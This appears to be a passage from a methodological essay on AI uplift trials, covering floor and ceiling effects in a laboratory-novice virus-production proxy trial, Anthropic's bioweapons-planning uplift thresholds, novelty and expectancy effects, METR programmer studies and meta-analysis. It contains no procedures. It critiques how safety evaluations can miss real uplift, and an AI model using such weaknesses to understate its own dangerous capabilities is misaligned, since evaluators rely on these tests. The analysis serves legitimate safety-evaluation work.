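Ceiling effects also occur in trials of AI assistance. One of the interventions in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) was training people to treat AI as a partner. On one task, 68% of participants scored the full 20 marks, and the training had no significant effect on the score (P = 0.22). A further analysis, which reduced the score to two categories, found an odds ratio of 2.07 (P = 0.02). That analysis was exploratory, so it is a reason to run another trial with a harder task, but not good evidence that the training works. The grading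 probably caused much of the ceiling. The language model that marked the work gave an average of 17.3, whereas human markers gave an average of 11.8 and used more of the scale.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues at Active Site shows that even an expensive and careful experiment can suffer from a floor effect. They recruited 153 adults in the Boston area with no more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to the AI arm and 76 to an internet-only control arm. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025.

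Participants in the AI arm could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before random assignment, so the course could not favour either arm. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and allowed as many attempts as time permitted. The assessors did not know who had used AI. Four control participants admitted using an AI tool at least once, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

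The five tasks used harmless materials to model parts of the work of producing a virus. Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task, and the counts below are calculated from those rates and the size of each arm.

| Outcome | AI arm (77) | Control arm (76) | Difference | P |
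|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | −1.4 points | 0.76 |
| Pipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | +4.2 points | 0.33 |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | +13.6 points | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | −2.8 points | 0.75 |
| Virus production (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | +6.3 points | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | +3.8 points | 0.29 |

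The P values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI. The more usual two-sided test would roughly double the P value for cell culture, so calling that result "almost significant" would overstate the evidence.

Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the cell culture result was significant, with success rates of 79.7% in the AI arm and 62.5% in the control arm (P = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable than the one in the table because AI may have affected who kept attending, just as it may have affected who finished the RAND trial.

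### How the floor shaped the headline

Hong and colleagues planned for much higher success rates than they observed. They assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks, and calculated that 75 people per arm would give 90% power. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but their prediction for the control arm was still about twice the actual rate.

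Most of the error came from two tasks. For molecular cloning, the plan assumed success rates of 58.5% without AI and 85.5% with it, but the actual rates were 18% and 16%. For virus production, it assumed 42% and 63%, but the actual rates were 12% and 18%. For cell culture, the control arm's rate was close to the assumed 53%.

Under the threshold model, the cell culture result is equivalent to a shift of about 0.36 standard deviations. If AI had shifted people's ability to complete the whole sequence by the same amount, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12.6%, an odds ratio of 2. The trial would probably have missed an effect of that size, because Hong and colleagues estimate that it had only 36% power to detect it. This doesn't show that AI did help that much. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction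 in success and a more than doubling.

Active Site explains the low completion rate by noting that the chance of passing all three tasks is the product of the chances of passing each, which is true only if each chance is calculated among people who passed the earlier tasks. Multiplying the rates in the table gives 1.2% for the control arm and 2.0% for the AI arm, or one or two people in each. In fact, five people in the control arm and four in the AI arm passed all three, because the same few people tended to succeed at everything and because participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. The headline result therefore depends on nine unusually capable or lucky people. If all nine would have succeeded with or without AI, a split of five and four is about what chance would produce.

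Active Site also says that single-task success rates were closer to 50%, which made differences easier to detect. That was true only of cell culture. Pipetting was near the ceiling, and the other three tasks were near the floor, with fewer than one in five people in either arm succeeding at each.

Lowering the pass mark is one way to deal with a floor effect. After the laboratory work had ended, Hong and colleagues cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because the amount of material they had supplied made the original too demanding. They did not yet know who had been in which arm, so they could not choose a mark that favoured AI. The decision could still have changed the size of the effect, as the three tasks in the model show. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilot studies or longer trials. A pilot of 20 people without AI would be enough to show that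 a task's success rate is 18% rather than the expected 58%, since about four people would succeed instead of about twelve.

### Partial progress and subgroups

Researchers can also get around a floor by recording how far people went before they failed. Hong and colleagues had registered an intermediate milestone for each of the four main tasks:

| Reached the milestone | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
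| Cell culture | 75.3% | 64.5% |
| Molecular cloning | 28.6% | 23.7% |
| Virus production | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| RNA measurement | 18.2% | 9.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The milestones came late in each task, and most people did not reach three of the four. Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm reached every step except the last one in molecular cloning.

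The AI arm led at 21 out of 22 steps, but the steps are not separate pieces of evidence. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so an early lead tends to persist. Suppose ten more people begin a task in the AI arm than in the other arm, and both arms then lose people at the same rate. The AI arm will be ahead at every later step, even if the chatbot only encouraged people to start.

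The early steps also suit a chatbot better than the later ones. They include starting a task, which participants reported themselves, and requesting materials, whether or not the materials were correct. In molecular cloning, participants with AI made their first request sooner than the control arm, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. Counting steps therefore reduces the floor effect but makes the test closer to the treatment. Early progress matters a great deal to a safety decision if people who get halfway in eight weeks would finish in six months, but very little if a later step would stop them anyway.

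Hong and colleagues' statistical model assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting past every step in a task by the same factor. In molecular cloning, the AI arm led at the early steps and trailed at the last one, so a single odds ratio describes neither part well. For this task, the share of each arm that reached each step is more informative than the odds ratio.

Hong and colleagues could analyse subgroups only in cell culture, because the other main tasks had too few successes. They found no significant sign that the effect of AI varied with participants' biology experience, experience with language models, nonverbal reasoning or use of YouTube searches, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out large variation. For each standard deviation of extra experience with language models, the odds ratio for AI fell by an estimated 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 72% fall to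 a 16% rise.

People who used the models more were not clearly more successful either. The odds ratio was 1.39 for each standard deviation of extra use, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Participants chose how much to use the models, and those whose work was going badly had more reason to ask for help, which could hide a benefit of use. Nonverbal reasoning predicted success more clearly, with an odds ratio of 1.91 per standard deviation across both arms.

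### A step that almost everyone passed

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND re-examined how Hong and colleagues had scored one of these steps. In the AI arm, 60 people requested materials for molecular cloning, and the original coding counted 56 of the requests as correct. Only 12 people completed the task. This suggested that most people knew what to use but failed at the hands-on work, which would mean that the need for practical skill protects against misuse even when good advice is available.

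But as Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, point out, many of those 56 had requested several items, of which the correct ones were only a part. They checked participants' notebooks to see what each person had used in their final attempt:

| AI arm, molecular cloning | People |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Counted as correct in the original coding | 56 |
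| Used a correct combination in the final attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

The apparent success rate at the hands-on stage is 12 out of 56 (21%) under the original coding and 12 out of 29 (41%) under the new coding.

The original measure had a ceiling. On that measure, 56 of 60 people (93%) passed, because anyone who requested enough items was likely to include the right ones. Only 29 of 60 (48%) passed the stricter measure, which leaves far more room to distinguish good choices from bad ones. Hong and colleagues found that both arms requested correct materials at similar rates, but the original measure was so lenient that it would show little difference even if one arm chose much better than the other.

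Rodriguez and colleagues say that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as" 41%, and they are right to be cautious. The 29 who made workable choices may also have been the more careful workers, in which case the other 31 would have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with the right materials. The total would have stayed at 12 of 60 if none of the 31 had succeeded, and risen to about 25 if they had done as well as the 29. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so better advice might have produced anywhere from no extra successes to 13. These counts cover only the AI arm, so they can't be used to estimate the difference between the arms.

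The recoding still weakens the trial as evidence that hands-on skill was the main obstacle, because that reading relied on a step that nearly everyone passed. At least some of the failures began with wrong choices, often after wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

### Why a high control score limits the ratio

Nobody can score above 100%, so the ratio of the AI arm's score to the control arm's cannot exceed 1/c, where c is the control arm's score. The AI arm can score at most ten times as high as a control arm that scores 10%, but only twice as high as one that scores 50%.

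| Test | Control score | Largest possible ratio | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, core tasks | 6.6% | 15 | 0.79 |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture | 55.3% | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| Hong and colleagues, pipetting | 77.6% | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| Zhang and colleagues, all tests | About 5% | About 20 | About 3.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 13-hour design task | 58.2% | 1.7 | 0.92 |

In cell culture, no chatbot could have matched the ratio of 3.4 found in the biology tests of Zhang and colleagues, because a starting rate of 55.3% cannot double. The increase from 55.3% to 68.8%, a ratio of 1.25, was 30% of the largest increase possible. In the biology tests, the increase from 5% to 17% was about 13% of the largest possible.

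This limit matters most when a company uses a ratio as a safety threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic published a trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The control group had basic internet resources, and other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of criteria.

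| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic concluded that uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk, and that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. The control group scored 25%, so even if everyone with Claude had written a perfect plan, the measured uplift would have been four times, which is below the upper threshold.

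Anthropic gave an alternative threshold of "raw uplift ≥ 0.8" but does not define the term in its account of the trial. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, the threshold was impossible to meet too, since the AI group would have needed to score 105%. If it means a score of 80% in the AI group, the threshold was achievable and would have corresponded to a ratio of 3.2.

The problem probably arose because the fivefold threshold came from an analysis of real-world risk. Few people could carry out a biological attack unaided, so the chance of success without AI is presumably far below 25%, and a fivefold increase is quite possible. People score much higher on a written plan without AI, because they earn marks for the parts they can look up. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations and says it used a similar threshold to be conservative, but a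 threshold that no result can reach makes the test less conservative.

The lower threshold was reachable, at a score of 70%, but Opus 4 fell below it with 63%. Its margin depended heavily on the control group. If the control group had scored 20% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have given a ratio of 3.15, above the threshold. With only 8 to 10 people in a group, one or two unusually good or bad plans could make that much difference. If each group had nine people and ±13 is the standard deviation of their scores, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.8 to 3.6. Other readings of ±13 would imply more uncertainty about the averages. Anthropic sensibly did not treat such an imprecise result as a pass. It judged the ratio close enough to the threshold that it could not rule out the need for its stricter safety level, ASL-3.

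The trial also had a floor. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so every group would have scored zero on a stricter test that accepted only plans without them, and no ratio could have been calculated. Partial credit made the groups distinguishable, but a score of 63% does not mean that a plan had a 63% chance of working. Later trials seem to have kept the scoring and added a count of the errors. According to *Section 2*, a summary of a later Anthropic system card, average scores in a virology uplift trial ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 in the best AI group. People using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. Counting errors helps because the count can keep falling after scores approach the maximum.

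Before a trial, developers can check whether a threshold is reachable by running a small pilot of the control arm and dividing 1 by its average score. This gives the largest possible ratio between the two arms' scores. If it is below the threshold, they need a harder test or a threshold in percentage points. A harder test requires more people. With a 5% pass rate in the control arm, about 46 people per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting a fivefold increase. If the control arm had only nine people, there would be a more than 60% chance that nobody in it passed at that rate.

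## Novelty, expectations and the effect of being studied

Participants in an uplift trial know whether they have a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial often can't tell whether their pill contains the drug. That knowledge may change how participants work. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues in interviews that hiding the treatment from participants is often infeasible. So even with a good test, the measured effect may combine the tool's help with people's reactions to having it, going without it or being studied.

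### Four reactions and the arms they change

| Reaction | Arm it changes | Effect on measured uplift | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty effect: the tool is new and exciting | AI arm | Usually enlarges it | Fades with use |
| Hawthorne effect: people know that researchers are studying them | Both arms | None on the difference, unless the arms react differently | Probably fades as people get used to it |
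| Expectancy effect: people act on what they believe AI will do | Either or both arms | Optimism about AI enlarges it, and doubt shrinks it | Follows people's experience with the tool |
| Reaction to going without AI | Control arm | Extra effort shrinks it, and discouragement enlarges it | Extra effort is hard to sustain, and discouragement may grow |

Education researchers call extra effort in a control group the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. If the tool's help and people's reactions simply add up, then:

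observed difference = effect of the tool + (reaction in the AI arm − reaction in the control arm)

Being studied can change a trial's risk ratio even when it affects both arms equally. Suppose a chatbot raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, and knowing about the study adds five points to each arm. The rates become 25% and 35%, so the difference is still 10 points, but the risk ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.4. Being studied could also affect the arms unequally. If participants avoid asking the chatbot blunt questions because researchers will read the chats, the AI arm might gain only two points instead of five, and the difference would fall to seven.

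### Novelty in the classroom

Teachers have been trying out new technology for decades, so education research should show how much novelty matters. Clark (1983), in *Reconsidering Research on Learning from Media*, reviewed studies that compared ways of delivering lessons and concluded that no medium improves learning in itself. Kozma (1994), in *Will Media Influence Learning?*, recounts that Clark compared media to a truck that delivers groceries but doesn't affect anyone's nutrition. Clark argued that when pupils did better with a newer medium, the teaching method or the novelty could explain the gain.

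Only the novelty explanation predicts that the gain will fade. If the gain came from better exercises in the computer lessons, it should last for as long as pupils use them. Comparing short studies with long ones is therefore a rough test. *Multimedia and learning*, a later review, reports that the gain does fade, citing Clark and a 1983 analysis by Kulik, Bangert and Williams among its sources. Across nearly 40 studies, the advantage over ordinary lectures was larger for groups that used the technology for four weeks or less, and it declined fairly strongly after eight weeks. The Education Endowment Foundation's *The Impact of Digital Technologies on Learning* (2012) similarly reports that technology works best when used regularly for 5 to 10 weeks, and that longer use is usually less effective.

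Other reviews by the Kuliks' group give less support. Kulik, Kulik and Cohen (1980), in *Effectiveness of Computer-based College Teaching*, combined 59 evaluations and found little relationship between the results and the design of the experiments. *Effectiveness of computer-based education in elementary schools* (1985) found an average d of 0.47 across 28 studies of interactive computer teaching, and no significant relationship between the studies' features and their results. Neither finding is specifically about study length, and reviews this small could easily miss a real pattern. If effects varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.4, a comparison of 14 short studies with 14 long ones would have a margin of error of about 0.3, so it could miss a fall in the average effect from 0.6 to 0.35.

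The evidence that novelty inflated effects in short studies is suggestive at best, because short and long studies also differ in other ways. A two-week study usually ends with a test of two weeks' material, and tests so close to the teaching tend to give larger effects whether or not the pupils are excited by the novelty. Stronger evidence would come from measuring the same pupils' advantage repeatedly as the technology became familiar.

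### The lighting experiments at Hawthorne

The Hawthorne effect is named after a Western Electric factory near Chicago, where engineers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927 to see whether it affected output. They studied three departments of women who mainly assembled telephone relays and wound coils of wire. In the textbook version, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the workers were responding to the attention.

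Nobody had properly analysed the original lighting data, which historians believed had been destroyed. Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston for *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2009). The engineers had altered the lights on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so each change took effect on a Monday. Output rose sharply on those Mondays, but it rose just as sharply on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same. Saturday output was always very low, so output rose on almost any Monday.

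Levitt and List did find hints of a subtler effect. Output was 3 to 4% higher while the experiments were running than before, after allowing for weather, holidays and long-term trends. But the difference disappeared when they compared days only within the same room and month. Workers also responded more to artificial light, which the engineers controlled and told them about, than to daylight. But a one-standard-deviation increase in artificial light raised output by less than 1%, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis.

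The reanalysis is stronger evidence against the textbook story than against the Hawthorne effect itself. The engineers studied only three rooms and did not assign them to conditions at random. They also recorded output before the experiments began and, in two of the rooms, for months after the lighting changes had stopped, so the data can show how workers responded to experiments with light but not how they would have worked unmeasured. Researchers therefore can't use the factory data to calculate a standard "Hawthorne correction" and subtract it from the result of an uplift trial.

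### Excitement against inexperience

New users of a chatbot may be excited by it, but they are also bad at using it. The following invented figures show how the two can combine in an eight-week trial:

| Percentage points of uplift | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help that a practised user gets | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Excitement | +8 | +3 | 0 |
| Inexperience | −12 | −5 | −1 |
| Measured uplift | 6 | 8 | 9 |

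A one-week trial here would understate the uplift. If the chatbot were easier to learn, so that inexperience lowered the week 1 result by only two points, the trial would measure 16 points and overstate the uplift. A single short trial can't show whether its result is too low or too high. Recruiting people who already use chatbots every day should reduce both distortions, because they are past the excitement and clumsiness of first use.

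The biology trial by Zhang and colleagues suggests that participants' feelings about AI are mixed. According to a language model's classification of their written comments, AI access raised the share of responses expressing confidence by 33 percentage points and the share expressing frustration by 39. On most of the tests, scores with AI improved as participants spent longer on a task, while control scores stayed largely flat. This is evidence that people gained from continued work with the models within a task, but it is little evidence about novelty, which would fade over weeks.

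Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that expectations may have biased their results, because there is no placebo for a language model. The risk was greatest for the ten participants who alternated between working with and without AI. After finishing a task with AI, they may have put less effort into the next one without it, which would make the uplift look larger.

### Developers who felt faster but worked more slowly

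People who expect an effect don't always experience it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

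The last column of this table applies each result to a task that would take an hour without AI:

| Estimate of AI's effect | Change in working time | One-hour task with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
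| Measured in the trial | +19% | 71 minutes |

The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on working time ran from a 2% to a 39% increase. If optimism had strongly influenced performance, the programmers should have been faster with AI. Either their optimism made little difference, or it partly offset an even larger slowdown. They also timed their own work, so optimism would more likely have led them to under-report their time with AI than to over-report it.

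Inexperience may explain part of the result. Although 93% of the programmers had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor, the AI code editor that METR gave them and taught them to use. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for 5, evidence against 6 and no clear answer on the other 10, and they could not entirely rule out that the experiment itself had an effect. The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people who knew their own code extremely well. The gap between what the programmers believed and what the trial measured is relevant to other studies too, because it shows that asking participants whether AI helped them is no substitute for a control condition.

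### Refusing to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers relied on AI agents, and one participant told METR that working the old way was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some programmers no longer wanted to take part in a study that would make them do half their work without AI. In surveys, 30 to 50% of the participants said they were keeping some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI.

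METR (2026) estimates that AI changed working time by −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for the returning programmers and by −4% (−15% to +9%) for the new ones. It considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take 2 hours without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and two that take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the programmer withholds the two long tasks to avoid doing them by hand, the measured saving will be only 10%.

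Random assignment can't correct for this, because the people and tasks drop out before assignment. Some programmers also failed to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look quicker than it is. METR also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Pay and attachment to AI both changed between the two trials, so comparing the trials can't show how much each contributed.

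Misuse trials are partly protected from this problem because researchers usually set the tasks. But they can still lose the people who rely on AI most, and those people may be the best guide to what ordinary users will be able to do in a few years. Active Site, for example, accepted only people who agreed to random assignment. Researchers should record how many candidates drop out when they learn they might have to work without AI, and how much those candidates normally use it.

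### Changing opinions in the Active Site laboratory

In Active Site's eight-week trial of laboratory novices, Hong and colleagues asked participants in both arms about AI in weeks 2 and 8. The AI arm's belief that the models were helping fell between the two surveys, while the control arm's belief that the models would have helped rose significantly. At the end of the trial, participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

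Hong and colleagues attribute the shift to the models' limitations, because the two arms reported similar effort and frustration. That is a reasonable explanation for the AI arm, whose members had often received wrong advice about materials, but it can't explain why the control arm grew more confident in tools it wasn't using. Control participants may have heard good things about AI elsewhere, or imagined that whatever they lacked would have solved their problems.

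These opinions could have pushed the measured uplift either way. An AI arm that was losing faith in its tool might have used it less or tried less hard, which would shrink the uplift. A control arm that increasingly felt deprived might have given up, which would enlarge it. The other records show little sign of either:

| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Average frustration, week 1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
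| Average frustration, week 8 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Average effort, week 1 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Average effort, week 8 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Met the attendance requirement | 64 of 76 | 64 of 77 |

Individual ratings had standard deviations of about 2, so the gaps between the arms in week 8 could easily be due to chance. The control arm's frustration fell over the trial, which counts against widespread discouragement, although people who had left by week 8 no longer contributed ratings. The nearly identical attendance across the arms is stronger evidence, because it covers everyone and doesn't depend on how people describe their feelings.

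The surveys also suggest that users' opinions are a poor way to judge a tool. METR's programmers thought that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. In Active Site's trial, the AI arm became less confident in AI even though it did slightly better than the control arm on most measures. A company that relied on users' impressions would have overestimated the benefit in the first case and might have underestimated it in the second.

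### Remedies and what each one leaves untouched

Blinding the markers prevents their expectations from influencing the scores, but it does not address participants' own reactions. At Active Site, participants submitted samples under code numbers, two couriers collected them, and staff assessed mixed batches from both arms without knowing who had used AI. Blinding matters most when marking requires judgement, as with written plans, but it may also be least effective there because a marker can recognise a chatbot's style. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, responses written with AI were about 38 words longer and 22 percentage points more likely to contain step-by-step lists. Researchers can ask markers to guess each participant's arm and check whether they do better than chance.

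Practice before measurement reduces inexperience and gives some of the excitement time to wear off. But both arms took Active Site's four-hour course, which may have taught half the participants to value a tool they then couldn't use. Four hours is also very little practice, and Hong and colleagues recommend more intensive and more frequent training in future trials.

Longer trials let novelty fade, but the tasks and models may also change during the trial. Participants in Active Site's AI arm gained access to GPT-5 on study day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. One of the five tasks opened only in session 23. A rise or fall in uplift from week to week could therefore reflect a new model, a new task or a change in enthusiasm.

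Estimating the effect separately for each week helps only if researchers measure something that can go down as well as up. Suppose AI produces ten extra successes in week 1 and none afterwards. A running total will still show a lead of ten in week 8. If researchers count only each week's new successes, the people who have already succeeded drop out of the comparison, leaving a weaker group in the AI arm. A better method is to give everyone new tasks of similar difficulty each week, in random order, and to keep the model the same throughout. A falling weekly difference would then suggest that novelty had inflated the early results, while a rising one would suggest that participants were learning to use the tool.

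Giving the control arm an alternative tool can balance the excitement. If a trial compares an old model with a new one, researchers can put both behind the same interface and not tell participants which they have, which comes close to the blinding of a drug trial. If a trial measures what AI adds to web search, the best available substitute for blinding is to give the control arm an unfamiliar search tool and introduce it with equal enthusiasm. Participants will still know it isn't a chatbot, and any help the search tool gives will reduce the measured uplift.

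Researchers can easily offer both arms the same incentives, but these don't always motivate both arms equally. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. A prize for success would instead be less motivating for control participants who think they can't succeed without AI. Researchers could use part of the payment to reward partial progress, and could promise the control arm free access to the AI system after the trial so that going without it is less disappointing.

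METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. It could also assign each programmer to use AI on all of their tasks or none of them. That would discourage people from withholding particular tasks, but METR expects more people to refuse to take part and the estimates to be less precise.

Researchers could measure the expectancy effect directly, which none of these remedies does, by giving half of each arm a modest description of what AI can do and the other half a glowing one. If the glowing description raised uplift by four points, expectations would clearly matter. Researchers should also ask participants about their expectations before assigning them to an arm. Active Site ran its baseline surveys in the fifth session, after participants had learned whether they had AI.

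### Whether motivation is part of the uplift

A chatbot that keeps a beginner trying may raise the success rate without giving any advice the beginner couldn't have found elsewhere. Paskov and colleagues say researchers can interpret behaviour driven by expectations either as a distortion to remove or as part of how people really use AI.

The case for including the effect of encouragement is that attackers also know when they have a chatbot. If encouragement leads more of them to start and fewer to give up, a trial that removed it would understate the danger. Some of the "onboarding" gains in the RAND cyber trial may have come from such encouragement. False confidence can also add to the danger by increasing the number of attempts, even when it doesn't make each one more likely to succeed. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, people with AI who said they were 100% confident scored only about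 0.45 on average.

The case against counting motivation as part of the effect is that a trial creates some motivation that doesn't exist outside it. Volunteers may enjoy free access to the latest models, or try harder because researchers are interested in them, while a determined attacker needs no such encouragement. Counting the control arm's disappointment is even harder to defend, because people without AI in 2021, the baseline in OpenAI's framework, did not feel that someone had withheld it from them.

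Motivation in the AI arm should count as part of the tool's effect if it comes from the tool and lasts, but discouragement that the trial causes in the control arm is a bias. An extra control arm with stronger incentives could help separate the effect of persistence from that of technical help. Suppose participants with AI work for six hours on average and 30% succeed, while ordinary controls work for four hours and 20% succeed. If extra pay keeps a second group of controls working for six hours and 26% of them succeed, persistence could account for about six of the ten points. The full ten points would then be the better estimate of the tool's effect for a half-hearted beginner, and the remaining four would be the better estimate for someone who would have kept trying anyway.

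## Averaging results from different trials

Most uplift trials are too small to give a precise answer on their own, but a meta-analysis can combine several by taking a weighted average of their effects. Higgins and Katsipataki's *Communicating comparative findings from meta-analysis in educational research* describes a review of 20 studies of volunteer tutoring, with an average sample of 41. The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.42, although only three studies found a statistically significant effect and two found a negative one. A reader who only counted the significant results would miss the average effect and think that volunteer tutoring rarely works.

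These findings are compatible. If tutoring had an effect of 0.30 in every study, a study of 41 pupils would have only about a one-in-six chance of reaching significance. We would expect about three significant results in 20, which is what the reviewers found.

### Fixed and random effects

Suppose one trial finds that a chatbot raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 2, and another finds a rise of 4 points, with a standard error of 4. A fixed-effect average assumes that both trials estimate the same true effect and differ only by chance. It weights each trial by its precision:

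average = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

Here yᵢ is a trial's effect and SEᵢ its standard error. The weights wᵢ are 1/4 and 1/16, so the first trial counts four times as much as the second. The average is 8.8 points, with a standard error of 1/√Σwᵢ, or 1.8.

A random-effects average allows the true effect to differ between trials, for example because one recruited more experienced people. It treats the true effects as spread around a mean with standard deviation τ (tau), and adds τ² to each trial's variance:

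wᵢ = 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²)

Researchers have to estimate τ² from how much the trials disagree. With k trials and the fixed-effect weights, one common method is:

Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − average)²

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

If chance were the only source of disagreement, Q would be about k − 1. Here Q is 1.8 and k − 1 is 1, which gives a τ² of 8. The new weights are 1/12 and 1/24, so the first trial now counts only twice as much as the second. The average falls to 8.0 points and its standard error rises to 2.8.

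The heterogeneity statistic I² expresses the same disagreement as a percentage:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

In the example it is 44%, meaning that an estimated 44% of the variation between the results is more than chance would produce. (If the formula gives a negative number, I² and τ² count as zero.)

A confidence interval around a random-effects average covers only the uncertainty about the mean. Someone planning a new trial needs the prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new, similar study would lie:

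average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is now the standard error of the average, and t comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. For about ten studies, t is a little over 2. With two trials there are no degrees of freedom, so the formula gives no interval.

### Programming with AI

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 effects from ten studies of programming courses, with 1,069 participants. Each study compared the exam scores of students who had learned with generative AI and students who had learned without it. The average effect, in Hedges' g (d corrected for small samples), was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47. I² was 86% and τ² was 0.25.

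These figures give a prediction interval of about −1.1 to +1.3. AI could therefore greatly help or greatly harm students in a new course of the same general kind.

Maier and colleagues also combined 16 effects on programmers' productivity. The average was 0.33 (0.09 to 0.58), with an I² of 99%. τ² was 0.22, slightly lower than in the learning studies, but I² was higher because the productivity studies were larger, so chance accounted for less of the variation. τ and the prediction interval measure how far apart the effects are, which I² does not. For productivity, the prediction interval runs from about −0.7 to +1.4, although the average is clearly above zero.

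A moderator analysis tests whether effects vary with some feature of the studies. The average effect on exam scores was 0.76 (0.24 to 1.28) when students could use AI in the exam and −0.06 (−0.36 to 0.24) when they could not. Whether AI was allowed in the exam accounted for about 45% of the heterogeneity. Only three studies allowed it, and they may have differed from the others in other ways, but the result makes sense because the two kinds of exam measure different things.

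The overall average of 0.14 represents neither the studies that allowed AI in the exam nor those that banned it. It is near zero largely because seven of the ten studies banned AI. If seven had allowed it instead, and the average for each kind of study had stayed the same, the overall average would have been about 0.5. The productivity average has the same weakness, because it combines effects of 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects.

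### Why an effect size belongs to the whole study

An average that depends on the mix of studies is awkward for readers of a single meta-analysis, but it is a much bigger problem for education's league tables, which compare averages from different mixes. In *Princesses are bigger than Elephants*, Simpson imagines people who collect photographs and record how much of each picture the subject fills. Elephants fill 18% on average and princesses 24%, so someone concludes that princesses are bigger. This is wrong because the share of the picture also depends on the lens and the photographer's distance, and people photograph elephants and princesses differently.

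Simpson argues that d works in the same way. It depends on the treatment, the control group, the participants and the test, so it is a property of the whole study. *Separating arguments from conclusions* (Simpson) describes a hypothetical trial in which pupils are taught one Hungarian word and then take a ten-word translation test. Almost everyone taught the word scores one and almost everyone else scores zero, so scores barely vary within each group and d is enormous. If the test is multiple choice, with four options for each word, guessing spreads out the scores and d falls to about 0.6, even though the pupils have learned the same single word.

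He suggests that d measures how clearly the difference between an experiment's groups stands out from the noise. Good researchers try to make it stand out, but some topics give them more freedom to do so. A league table may therefore rank topics by how sensitive an experiment on them can be.

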